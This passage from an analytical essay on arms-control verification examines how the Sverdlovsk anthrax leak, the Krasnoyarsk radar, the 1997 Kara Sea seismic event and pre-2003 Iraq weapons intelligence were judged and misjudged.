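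This is a good argument for a low alarm threshold, but the Carter administration had already raised the alarm in 1980, when it passed the reports to the UN without vouching for them and asked for an investigation. Haig went further and announced that the United States had found the poison. He could still have demanded access to Laos while waiting for a second laboratory's results.

Similarly, Tucker would accept a "preponderance of evidence", the standard in civil lawsuits, for voicing concern or asking for an inspection. But he wants something close to the criminal standard for an accusation meant to persuade other governments to impose sanctions. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of good methods, not from careless work. He also thinks that a government making such a serious charge must be ready to release its evidence, even if this does some harm to its intelligence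 sources. American officials claimed to have compelling secret evidence but were still refusing to declassify it when he wrote.

Meselson and Robinson recommend ordinary good practice. Interviewers should avoid leading questions, return to the same witnesses, and question others who were there. A second, independent laboratory should confirm any trace of poison, and outside experts should be able to challenge the theory before a government adopts it. The Reagan administration made the charge without asking the president's science adviser or the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the evidence.

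Tucker also wants a trained and independent team, rather than the accuser, to run the investigation, with a right of access and procedures that governments have agreed on in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also covers toxins, gives inspectors the right to visit the places affected, take samples and interview witnesses. When Tucker wrote in 2001, negotiators were drafting similar rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed later that year.

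## Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk: accusations that proved correct

Two other American charges against the Soviet Union from this period were true. One concerned an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the other a radar station that an American satellite found near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, in 1983. Soviet officials had an innocent explanation for each, and some of the American scientists who had rightly doubted the charges about yellow rain and nuclear tests found these explanations credible.

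### Tainted meat or a laboratory leak

Anthrax mainly infects sheep and cattle. People can catch it through the skin, from infected meat or by breathing in the bacterium's spores. A large outbreak of the inhaled form would point to Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in Sverdlovsk, as the source.

The first reports reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Declassified documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show how the American view hardened. At first the CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame stored weapons agents. Analysts then reviewed satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA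 called the evidence of an accident circumstantial but "compelling". The Soviet government said people had eaten tainted meat. In March 1980 the State Department rejected this explanation and sought confidential talks between medical specialists.

Some evidence supported the meat story. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, who later investigated yellow rain, to review the evidence. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), he recalled that textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of four to seven days, but people had been dying for six weeks. That seemed to fit the meat story better, because people could have kept bad meat in a refrigerator and eaten it long after a cloud of spores had passed. American analysts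 reconciled the timing with an airborne release by supposing that the cloud caused the early deaths and infected meat caused the later ones. Meselson's working group rated an airborne release "probable", the middle of the CIA's three grades, but he was not convinced and wanted to go and investigate.

Soviet officials turned down Meselson's requests to visit Sverdlovsk, but in 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their case. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the doctors described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of the disease, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. An editorial in the Federation of American Scientists' *A New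 Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) treated the American version as largely discredited.

Doubting the American version was reasonable, given the incubation period in the textbooks, but preferring the Soviet version was harder to justify. The accused government had supplied almost all the evidence for it, and no outsider had been able to check it.

### How the victims' workplaces settled the question

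Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President Bush that the outbreak came from an accident at a military biological facility. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted this. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon cast doubt on the statement.

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 dead people that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and relatives of the dead to find out where each victim had worked and where they had been in the days before falling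 ill. The team counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

The victims' homes were spread over the southern part of the city, so the researchers mapped where the victims had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April 1979. Of the 66 victims whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had daytime locations in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern city limit, and three more lived in it. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes that week at the army base next to Compound 19. One man's diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April.

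Extended southward, the strip passed through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 km away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of the readings from the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. Bad meat from one canteen could hardly explain why pensioners, reservists and sheep fell ill along a straight line, though it might have explained a cluster at the ceramics factory, where 18 of the victims worked. Autopsy specimens also showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

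The textbooks had understated how long anthrax can incubate. The study's case table gives a date of onset for 50 of the people who died, and 35 of them fell ill more than a week after 2 April. The longest incubation period was 43 days. Experiments from the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that spores could survive for weeks in the lungs of monkeys, and that some animals took about 90 days to fall ill. The best argument for the Soviet account had therefore rested on a wrong incubation period, much as the best argument against Soviet nuclear tests had rested on a wrong constant for the Nevada rock.

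### The programme behind the leak

The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, so a leak from a military laboratory did not by itself prove a violation. Officers at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine, so the quantity of spores was important.

Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from deaths at the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. A US Defense Department estimate implied that 8,000 spores would kill half of the people who inhaled them. With that figure, and if people vary in susceptibility as much as the monkeys in one large experiment did, nine spores would be enough to kill 2%. According to a model of the plume's spread, that dose corresponds to a release of four billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. If instead everyone is equally susceptible and it takes 45,000 spores to kill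 half of them, it takes about 1,300 to kill 2%, and the release would have been nearly a gram.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1986 that as much as 10 kg escaped, over 10,000 times the larger figure. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his estimate. But the size of the leak could not establish the laboratory's purpose, because even a plant that produced tons of spores could have released only a gram.

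Better evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the directorate that ran the programme's nominally civilian institutes, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Others traced the accident to a vent filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace. After the accident the Soviet Union had to stop production at Sverdlovsk and built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials first entered the Stepnogorsk plant in 1995. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration had understated the Soviet programme even though it had warned that the programme was full-scale.

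Some Russian officers never accepted the finding. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody at the base had fallen ill and that an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days. But the government's compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19, and his second claim relies on the old mistake about anthrax's incubation period.

### A radar in the wrong place

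The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A country can produce interceptor rockets fairly quickly, but the large radars that guide them take years to build. The treaty restricted radars so that each side would have years of warning if the other began to build a nationwide defence.

Early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Powerful phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can follow hundreds of targets at once. A separate rule banned them except for a few purposes, including tracking objects in space.

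The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that cloud and long Arctic nights had hidden several years of construction before a satellite first detected the radar in July 1983. The Reagan administration included it among the seven charges it made in January 1984. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal.

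John Pike and Jonathan Rich thought this "fairly credible" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). They reached that view by elimination. The radar was too far inland to give good early warning and poorly placed to defend missile bases. It could follow fewer than a tenth of the satellites in orbit, so routine tracking was unlikely. That left guiding weapons against satellites, for which the location was ideal. They dismissed the possibility that Soviet planners had simply wanted to avoid building on Arctic permafrost, because the Soviet Union had plenty of experience building on it.

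In fact, that was the main reason. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) traces the radar to a 1979 plan to modernise and extend early-warning coverage. It was the same type as two early-warning radars that the Soviet Union was already building. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on the memoir of two Soviet arms control experts, recounts that a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant brutal conditions and no existing infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site and relied on the space-tracking story. Pike and Rich had assumed that the planners would pick the best place for the job.

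The American government was probably also wrong about the radar's purpose. Officials said it could direct a nationwide missile defence, although Robert Gates of the CIA acknowledged in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that analysts disagreed about how well it suited that role. The charge was correct either way, because a radar at that site was illegal for both missile defence and early warning.

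### The congressional visit and the Soviet admission

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional aides and two scientists spend four hours at the Krasnoyarsk radar site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they took about 1,000 photographs and brought back samples of concrete. They found shoddy buildings, at least two years from completion, with no protection against a nuclear blast. The delegation concluded that the radar did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

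The visitors' observations were good evidence against a role in missile defence, but had little bearing on whether the radar's location was legal. The visitors had a narrow legal argument that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, since the treaty forbade parties to "deploy" such radars and this one was unfinished. But the rule would give little warning if it applied only to finished radars. The State Department replied that the findings did not change its conclusion.

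By then, Soviet leaders were treating the radar as a bargaining chip. That November, in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1987) proposed keeping work at the site frozen if the United States took similar steps at its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment in return for a promise that neither country would leave the treaty for ten years. In August 1988, a Soviet negotiator privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place.

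The American government was sure of the violation but could not agree on a response. A paper attached to Colin Powell's 1988 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* describes the debate over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Most advisers thought the grounds were sufficient. Opponents pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend anything, and that a declaration without action might look weak. Under both options in the paper, the United States would not enter new treaties on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had resolved the violation.

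In October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar was an "open violation". He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### Would a lower bar have helped?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was the easier case to prove. It was a fixed, ten-storey building, so satellites could measure its position and the direction it faced, and the treaty's rule for early-warning radars depended on both. Satellites could not show its purpose, which mattered because the treaty made an exception for radars used for space tracking. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* blamed the negotiators of 1972, whose failure to define the difference between the types of radar had "provided the cover story".

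At Sverdlovsk the cloud was gone within hours. The useful evidence was in cemeteries, pathologists' notes and families' memories, and the wind records were in an archive in Colorado. Meselson told Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* that in 1980 he had noticed that four of the cases lay in a straight line. He thought a highway might explain it. To rule that out, he needed to know where dozens of other victims had been in the first week of April, and only people in Sverdlovsk could tell him.

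The weapons programme continued for the thirteen years between the outbreak and Yeltsin's admission. Yeltsin said that after the outbreak the head of the KGB had the defence minister order the production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories moved to another region. The Krasnoyarsk radar had little military effect because it never operated. In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The dispute over the radar did more damage politically, because it gave opponents of arms control their clearest example of Soviet cheating and held up a treaty to reduce strategic weapons.

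A lower bar for accusation would have changed little. The United States rejected the Soviet explanation that tainted meat caused the outbreak within a year, and it made its accusation about the radar within six months of finding the site. Accusing on weaker evidence would mostly have produced more charges like yellow rain, which probably made Meselson and others more sceptical about Sverdlovsk. Investigators lacked access to Sverdlovsk. Once they had it, two summers of interviews settled the question that a decade of intelligence reports had left open. At Krasnoyarsk, access led to a misleading verdict, and the American refusal to sign new treaties probably did more to get the radar dismantled.

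Meselson argues that a right to demand inspections is worth having even if nobody uses it, because officials planning a violation can no longer assure each other that inspectors will never get in. Such a right might have made the managers of the anthrax programme hesitate. It would have been less likely to stop the builders of the radar, who could hardly have expected to hide it from satellites and had prepared an excuse instead.

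## The Kara Sea seismic event of August 1997

Satellites could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but they can photograph only the preparations for a small underground nuclear test. Those preparations look much like the ones for a legal experiment, so seismographs have to supply the rest of the evidence. In August 1997 the US government combined satellite pictures with seismic records of a small tremor and complained to Russia about a suspected nuclear test. The tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from Russia's test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

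The United States and Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, in September 1996. The treaty had not entered into force, and President Clinton was about to ask the Senate to approve it. The last test at Novaya Zemlya was on 24 October 1990. A Russian return to testing would have ended a ban that Congress had imposed on American tests.

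### Twelve days from tremor to headline

Drawing on interviews with officials, Smith (1997) reports in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that suspicion began before the tremor. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, had recently visited the test site, and satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground and cables running to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past tests. The Air Force office that monitors foreign tests sent a plane downwind of the site on the 14th, but its detectors found no trace of an explosion.

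The tremor, of about magnitude 3.5, occurred at 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August. A prototype of the treaty's data centre, in Arlington, Virginia, received signals from stations in Russia and Scandinavia. Within about an hour, its computers had located the event in the Kara Sea, some 100 km from the test site. The best-placed station in the region, an array of sensors in northern Norway called ARCESS, was under repair.

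The Air Force told the CIA about the event on 18 August, and about ten specialists from several agencies held an emergency meeting. They thought some of the signals resembled those of past explosions. The event had also happened at 5:11 a.m. at the site, which seemed close enough to the hour to fit the punctuality of past tests. The specialists discarded the Russian and Swedish readings because they thought the instruments were poorly calibrated. They concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Whoever drafted the alert to senior officials placed the event at the test site without mentioning this doubt and mistakenly entered the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test.

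On 20 August the National Security Council called a meeting of the agencies concerned. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain strongly, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow made a similar complaint. The US government asserted that a nuclear explosion had probably taken place, according to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998). The next day Frode Ringdal, the director of the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, sent the Pentagon a long fax in which he concluded that the event was "quite confidently located offshore", at least 100 km from the test site (quoted in Sykes, 1997, *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*).

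The story leaked anyway on 28 August, when The Washington Times reported that Pentagon officials had "high confidence" that a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons had taken place. The council's staff had a statement ready for such a leak. Cerniello records in *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* that a Pentagon spokesman announced a "seismic event with explosive characteristics" near the test range and added that the government had reached no conclusions. Mikhailov replied that the event was an ordinary earthquake and that the work at the site consisted of permitted experiments, which use conventional explosives and produce no nuclear yield.

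The American position then softened slowly. On 2 September, according to the Acronym Institute's *Scare Over Seismic Event in Russia* (1997), a Pentagon spokesman said that experts disagreed about whether the event had been on land or at sea. Two days later a classified Air Force study concluded that it had occurred offshore, 130 km south-east of the site, and was probably natural. In mid-October Robert Bell, who handled defense programs at the National Security Council, still told Smith that it was "more likely than not explosive". The CIA and the White House dropped the claim only in early November, eleven weeks after the tremor.

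### Finding the place

Earthquakes and explosions both produce compressional (P) waves and shear (S) waves. S waves travel at roughly half the speed of P waves, so the time between the two arrivals grows with distance. Van der Vink and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 8 km of distance for each second between the arrivals. A single station can give only the distance to the event, which places it somewhere on a circle around the station. Circles from several stations cross at the source.

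A research station in northern Finland, known as KEV, recorded both the 1990 nuclear test and the new event. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, found that the gap was about eight seconds longer for the new event. Over such long paths the waves pass through deeper and faster rock, so each extra second adds close to 10 km, rather than the 8 km of the rule of thumb. The new event was therefore about 80 km farther from the station than the test site, whatever its direction. Richards and Kim give the distances as 1,048 km to the 1990 test and 1,127 km to the new event. A report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), reached the same result. Using data from a second station, on Spitsbergen, it placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km south-east of the test site.

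American analysts seem to have relied on a different Finnish station, at Lahti, which could not have shown them this. Lahti happens to be roughly 1,800 km from both the test site and the source of the tremor, so the gap was almost the same as in 1990. Van der Vink and colleagues think the analysts took this match as a sign that the event was at the test site. The analysts had also discarded so many readings that their error ellipse, the area likely to contain the true position, covered both the test site and the source. Seismologists who used the Arlington centre's data calculated ellipses that all lay in the sea, whatever rock structure they assumed.

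*Comparison of location procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2002) later showed that ellipses based on so few readings can suggest more accuracy than the data support. Even so, the Arlington centre's reviewed position was within 20 km of NORSAR's best estimate.

### Earthquake or explosion?

The event's location is almost enough to rule out a nuclear test. The water there is about 400 metres deep. A bomb under the seabed would have needed a large drilling operation, and a bomb in the water would have produced radioactivity and loud underwater sound. The CIA looked for signs of all three and found none.

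Seismologists can also compare the strength of the P and S waves. An explosion pushes outwards and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces relatively strong S waves. The P/S ratio is therefore usually higher for explosions. At KEV, Richards and Kim found a lower ratio for the 1997 event than for a few nuclear explosions. In the Los Alamos report, which used frequencies above 4 hertz, the event's ratio fell among those of the region's earthquakes and was clearly separate from those of the explosions.

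Ringdal had corrected the American location, but he did not accept this second argument. He called the P/S ratio inconclusive in his centre's analysis, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, and explained why a year later in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (Ringdal, 1998). Two seismometers less than 30 km apart had recorded the same nuclear explosion in 1972 with P/S ratios that differed by a factor of four, so a smaller difference at a single station proves little. The ratio also rose steadily with magnitude among explosions at Novaya Zemlya. A low ratio might therefore show only that an event was small, and the 1990 test that Richards and Kim used for comparison was about a hundred times larger than the tremor.

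This is a fair criticism of Richards and Kim's comparison, but it weakens the Los Alamos result less. Ringdal's evidence that the ratio depends on event size came from frequencies below 3 hertz, where the ratio separates earthquakes from explosions poorly. He thought the effect might persist at higher frequencies but had no data to test it. The problem is worse for even smaller events, such as the one near China's test site in 2020.

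Ringdal still considered the source "unresolved" in October 1998, and the CIA's reviewers had also been cautious. The agency's director, George Tenet, had asked four outside experts to examine the affair. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), issued on 4 November, gives their conclusion that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity at the site and was not nuclear. Their reservation was that experts could not tell with certainty from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the four, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith two weeks earlier that the event was not ambiguous and was an earthquake. His statement is compatible with the reservation if the reservation covers only the seismic records, not the water depth or the absence of any drilling.

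Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. Ringdal's team had found a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place about four hours after the main one. *Detecting the aftershock of the 16 August 1997 Kara Sea event* (Gibbons and Ringdal, 2005) showed that the two tremors left nearly identical traces at Amderma, the closest station, as an earthquake and its aftershock would. It also said that the event was generally accepted to be an offshore earthquake. Schweitzer and Kennett used records from 23 stations to calculate a depth of at least 10 km and probably about 20 km. According to Sykes, the deepest nuclear test on record was at about 4 km. But the depth estimate needed the Amderma readings, which reached the seismologists only weeks after the event, so nobody could have made it in August.

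### Two signals read as one

A rough calculation shows why the coincidence was so persuasive. Ringdal lists three small events of disputed or natural origin near Novaya Zemlya between the last nuclear test and the summer of 1997, roughly one every two years. The chance of one falling in a particular three-day period is about 0.4%, whereas a nuclear test of any size would almost certainly have caused a tremor. A tremor during the suspicious activity was therefore about 240 times as likely if there had been a test as if there had not. An analyst who had put the chance that the activity was leading to a nuclear test at only 1% should have raised it to about 70% after the tremor.

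That reasoning works only if the tremor could have come from the test site. A bomb there would almost never produce readings that point to a spot 100 km away, so a reliable location in the sea cancels nearly all of the evidence for a bomb. The analysts seem instead to have let the activity at the site influence where they placed the tremor. A senior Pentagon official told Smith that the activity had left the intelligence agencies "leaning forward and spring-loaded".

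The calculation also considers only one three-day period. If the site looked busy on 30 days a year, there would be about a 25% chance of an earthquake on at least one of those days over seven years. A similar coincidence had already happened in January 1996, when officials suspected a test because of activity at the site and a magnitude 2.4 tremor. The tremor was more than 200 km from the site and proved to be an earthquake. Sykes counts five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, four of which Defense Department officials had called suspicious or ambiguous.

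The United States could have faced the same mistaken accusation. On 12 September 1997, an earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck the American test site in Nevada. Keeny points out in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake* that this was a few days before a permitted American experiment there, with preparations much like those in Russia.

Each piece of evidence was also weaker than it looked. Van der Vink and colleagues say that preparations for permitted experiments are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test, so analysts could hardly tell them apart in satellite pictures. The "explosive characteristics" referred partly to how sharply the waves began, but Sykes notes that earthquakes also send out sharp waves in some directions. The Washington Times also cited a depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but nobody had measured the depth. Analysts enter zero by default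 when the stations are too far away to determine it.

### Why the correction took eleven weeks

In early September, the specialists who had issued the alert changed their view and reported that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity. But their new report was classified, and six weeks later Bell was still talking as if he had not seen it.

The CIA also required less evidence to raise the alarm than to withdraw it. In August it had given what one official called a "fast answer" from partial data, but it wanted "positive evidence" before it would call the event an earthquake. Such evidence was hard to get because few earthquakes in the area were available for comparison. This difference in standards is reasonable while an inquiry is private, but once the suspicion was public, it left Russia under suspicion by default.

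No neutral body could clear Russia either, because the United States and other governments had insisted during the treaty negotiations that the international data centre only supply data and leave each government to judge what an event was. The director of the prototype centre in Arlington planned to tell a conference on 25 September that the event was most likely an earthquake, but defense officials withdrew permission for the talk. The official responsible told Smith that nobody had vetted the paper in time, while others privately called the withdrawal censorship.

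Sykes suspects that the leaks were meant mainly to discredit the test ban. He notes that the leak about the 1996 tremor also came at a delicate moment, during the treaty negotiations. The timing gives his suspicion some support, but he offers no direct evidence of intent. The garbled alert and officials' reluctance to admit a mistake explain most of what happened.

### Was the alarm reasonable?

Bell defended the government at a press conference that the Arms Control Association published as *The Issues Behind the CTB Treaty Ratification Debate*. He said the United States had never accused Russia of testing but had asked for help explaining an event that might have been a test. The government had to move quickly, he said, because the seismic data were already on the internet and a leak was likely.

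Norway and Finland also asked Russia for an explanation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. McMahon's *Russian Officials Deny Testing Nuclear Weapons* quotes a Finnish radiation safety official who said that Finland's seismologists had identified an explosion. Even Ringdal's first report acknowledges that early analysis in Arlington allowed for a location on land and found explosion-like signals. The CIA's experts agreed that Russia had been carrying out weapons experiments at the site that week.

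All this justifies an alarm on 18 August and a question to Moscow, since a missed nuclear test would have been serious and asking would have done little harm. The complaint of 20 August is harder to defend. If it asserted a probable explosion, as van der Vink and colleagues report, it was effectively an accusation. Russia treated it as one and, according to RFE/RL (1997), demanded an apology. No urgent decision depended on the answer. The Arlington centre had confirmed the event's offshore location by about 18 August, and the Norwegian fax arrived the day after the complaint. The Pentagon's announcement on 28 August is the hardest to defend, because the fax had arrived a week earlier.

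### The Senate and the test ban

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September, while his officials were still calling the event unresolved. Opponents could argue either that the event was a nuclear test and Russia had cheated, or that nobody could tell what it was and the treaty was therefore unverifiable. Senator Jon Kyl had made the first argument on 29 August, asking when the administration would "get serious about Russian violations".

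Richards and Kim drew the opposite conclusion. The network had detected and located a very small event even with its best station out of service, so it could probably monitor the site down to magnitude 3. That corresponds to an ordinary underground explosion of about 50 tons. If the tester weakened the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling, an explosion of a few kilotons could produce the same magnitude.

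Bell argued that the uncertainty was a reason to approve the treaty, which would provide for consultations and on-site inspections. But Keeny pointed out that an inspection could cover only 1,000 square kilometres around the event, which in this case would have been seabed. Inspectors would have had no right to visit the test site, where the activity had caused the suspicion. Sykes proposed measures for the site itself, including seismographs and an agreement to consider halting the permitted experiments.

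The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, partly blames the CIA for the rejection. Ten days before the vote, The Washington Post reported that the agency believed it could not monitor very small Russian tests well enough to be sure of compliance. The new doubts concerned activity at Novaya Zemlya on two days that September. On one of those days, the Norwegian network would have detected a tremor as small as magnitude 1.8, equivalent to about one ton of explosive, but it recorded nothing from the site.

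The Kara Sea event was probably a minor cause of the defeat. Opponents had prepared for months and doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, and the 1999 dispute was about explosions too small for seismographs to detect. But the false alarm had never been clearly retracted in public. In the week of the vote, The Washington Times was still quoting officials who called the 1997 earthquake a suspected nuclear test.

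## Iraq's weapons programmes and the war of 2003

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, having accused it of keeping chemical and biological weapons and of trying to build nuclear ones. Iraq had no such weapons. Suspicion had distorted American and British judgments, as it had when analysts let suspicious activity at a test site influence where they placed the Kara Sea earthquake. In this case the suspicion came from years of real deception by Iraq, and it affected how the two governments interpreted almost every piece of evidence.

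### What the inspectors missed before 1991

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main research centre. In other buildings there, and at sites the inspectors never saw, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran the agency at the time, later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the official British investigation of the war, that the safeguards had been inadequate because inspectors could not go to undeclared places. Better material accounting would not have helped, since it covers only declared material.

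After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range over 150 km. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear disarmament, and a new commission, UNSCOM, oversaw the rest. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear programme and did not declare its biological one, which UNSCOM uncovered only in 1995. In 1991 Saddam Hussein had also ordered officials to destroy most of the banned weapons without inviting the inspectors. This violated the Council's order and destroyed the best evidence Iraq could later have offered in its defence.

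These discoveries raised estimates of what Iraq might still be hiding. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that Iraqi concealment led Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to estimate Iraq's capabilities on a worst-case basis, without always admitting it, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*. Politicians then added their own margin of caution to estimates that already included one, as officials had done with the yields of Soviet tests. In September 2002 William Hague, a former Conservative leader, reminded the House of Commons that intelligence services had underestimated almost every new nuclear power since 1949. Tony Blair, the prime minister, agreed that inaction was the greater danger.

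### The American estimate of October 2002

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and stayed away for almost four years. In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, members of Congress asked for a national intelligence estimate, a joint judgment by all the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one on Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, and they finished this one within weeks.

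The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary of that estimate, stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. Analysts admitted in the same sentence as the tonnage that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. They also judged, with high confidence, that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, so any gap in the evidence could count as a sign of Iraqi secrecy.

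The claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme depended heavily on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of them, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Experts at the US Department of Energy judged the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and pointed out that the buyers had made little effort to hide what they were doing. The bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had revived its programme. The Energy Department believed that it had, even though it did not count the tubes as evidence.

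Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that the tubes' tolerances were suspiciously tight for rockets. IAEA inspectors traced those tolerances through Iraqi design papers and committee minutes. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that Iraqi engineers had set the original figures before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that committees had changed them whenever the project ran into trouble. He found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

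The estimate also included a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger might sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The State Department's bureau called such claims "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium in a store that the IAEA inspected every year. Blix wondered why Iraq would import more of a material so far from usable in a weapon. ElBaradei took the reports more seriously at first, and told Blair in February that there could be only one reason for such an import.

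The agency then obtained the documents behind the reports and, Blix recalled, needed less than a day to see that they were forged. Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* cites a Washington Post account of crude errors in them, such as the names of officials who did not hold the relevant posts at the time. British officials said that their own claim about African uranium rested on other sources. In the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), ElBaradei acknowledged that a forgery did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. The discovery did remove the most specific evidence that Iraq had tried to obtain it.

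On biological weapons, the analysts wrote without qualification that Iraq "has mobile facilities" for making germs and toxins. Their main source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. German intelligence officers passed on his reports but would not let the Americans question him before the war. UN inspectors who looked for the vehicles found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. After the invasion, Kurdish forces seized one suspicious trailer and American troops found another, but CBS News reported that neither contained any biological agent or showed signs of having produced one.

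### From "unaccounted for" to "existing"

Most of Iraq's supposed chemical and biological stocks were calculated by subtraction. UNSCOM took what Iraq had possessed before its war with Iran in the 1980s, deducted what Iraq had used in that war or destroyed, and listed the remainder as unresolved. The remainder was large and included about 10,000 litres of anthrax, but nobody knew exactly how much Iraq had fired at Iran or destroyed in 1991. Blix had assumed that Iraqi officials kept excellent records, so he found the gaps suspicious. He later thought the records had probably been poorer than he supposed, especially for the last days of the Gulf War.

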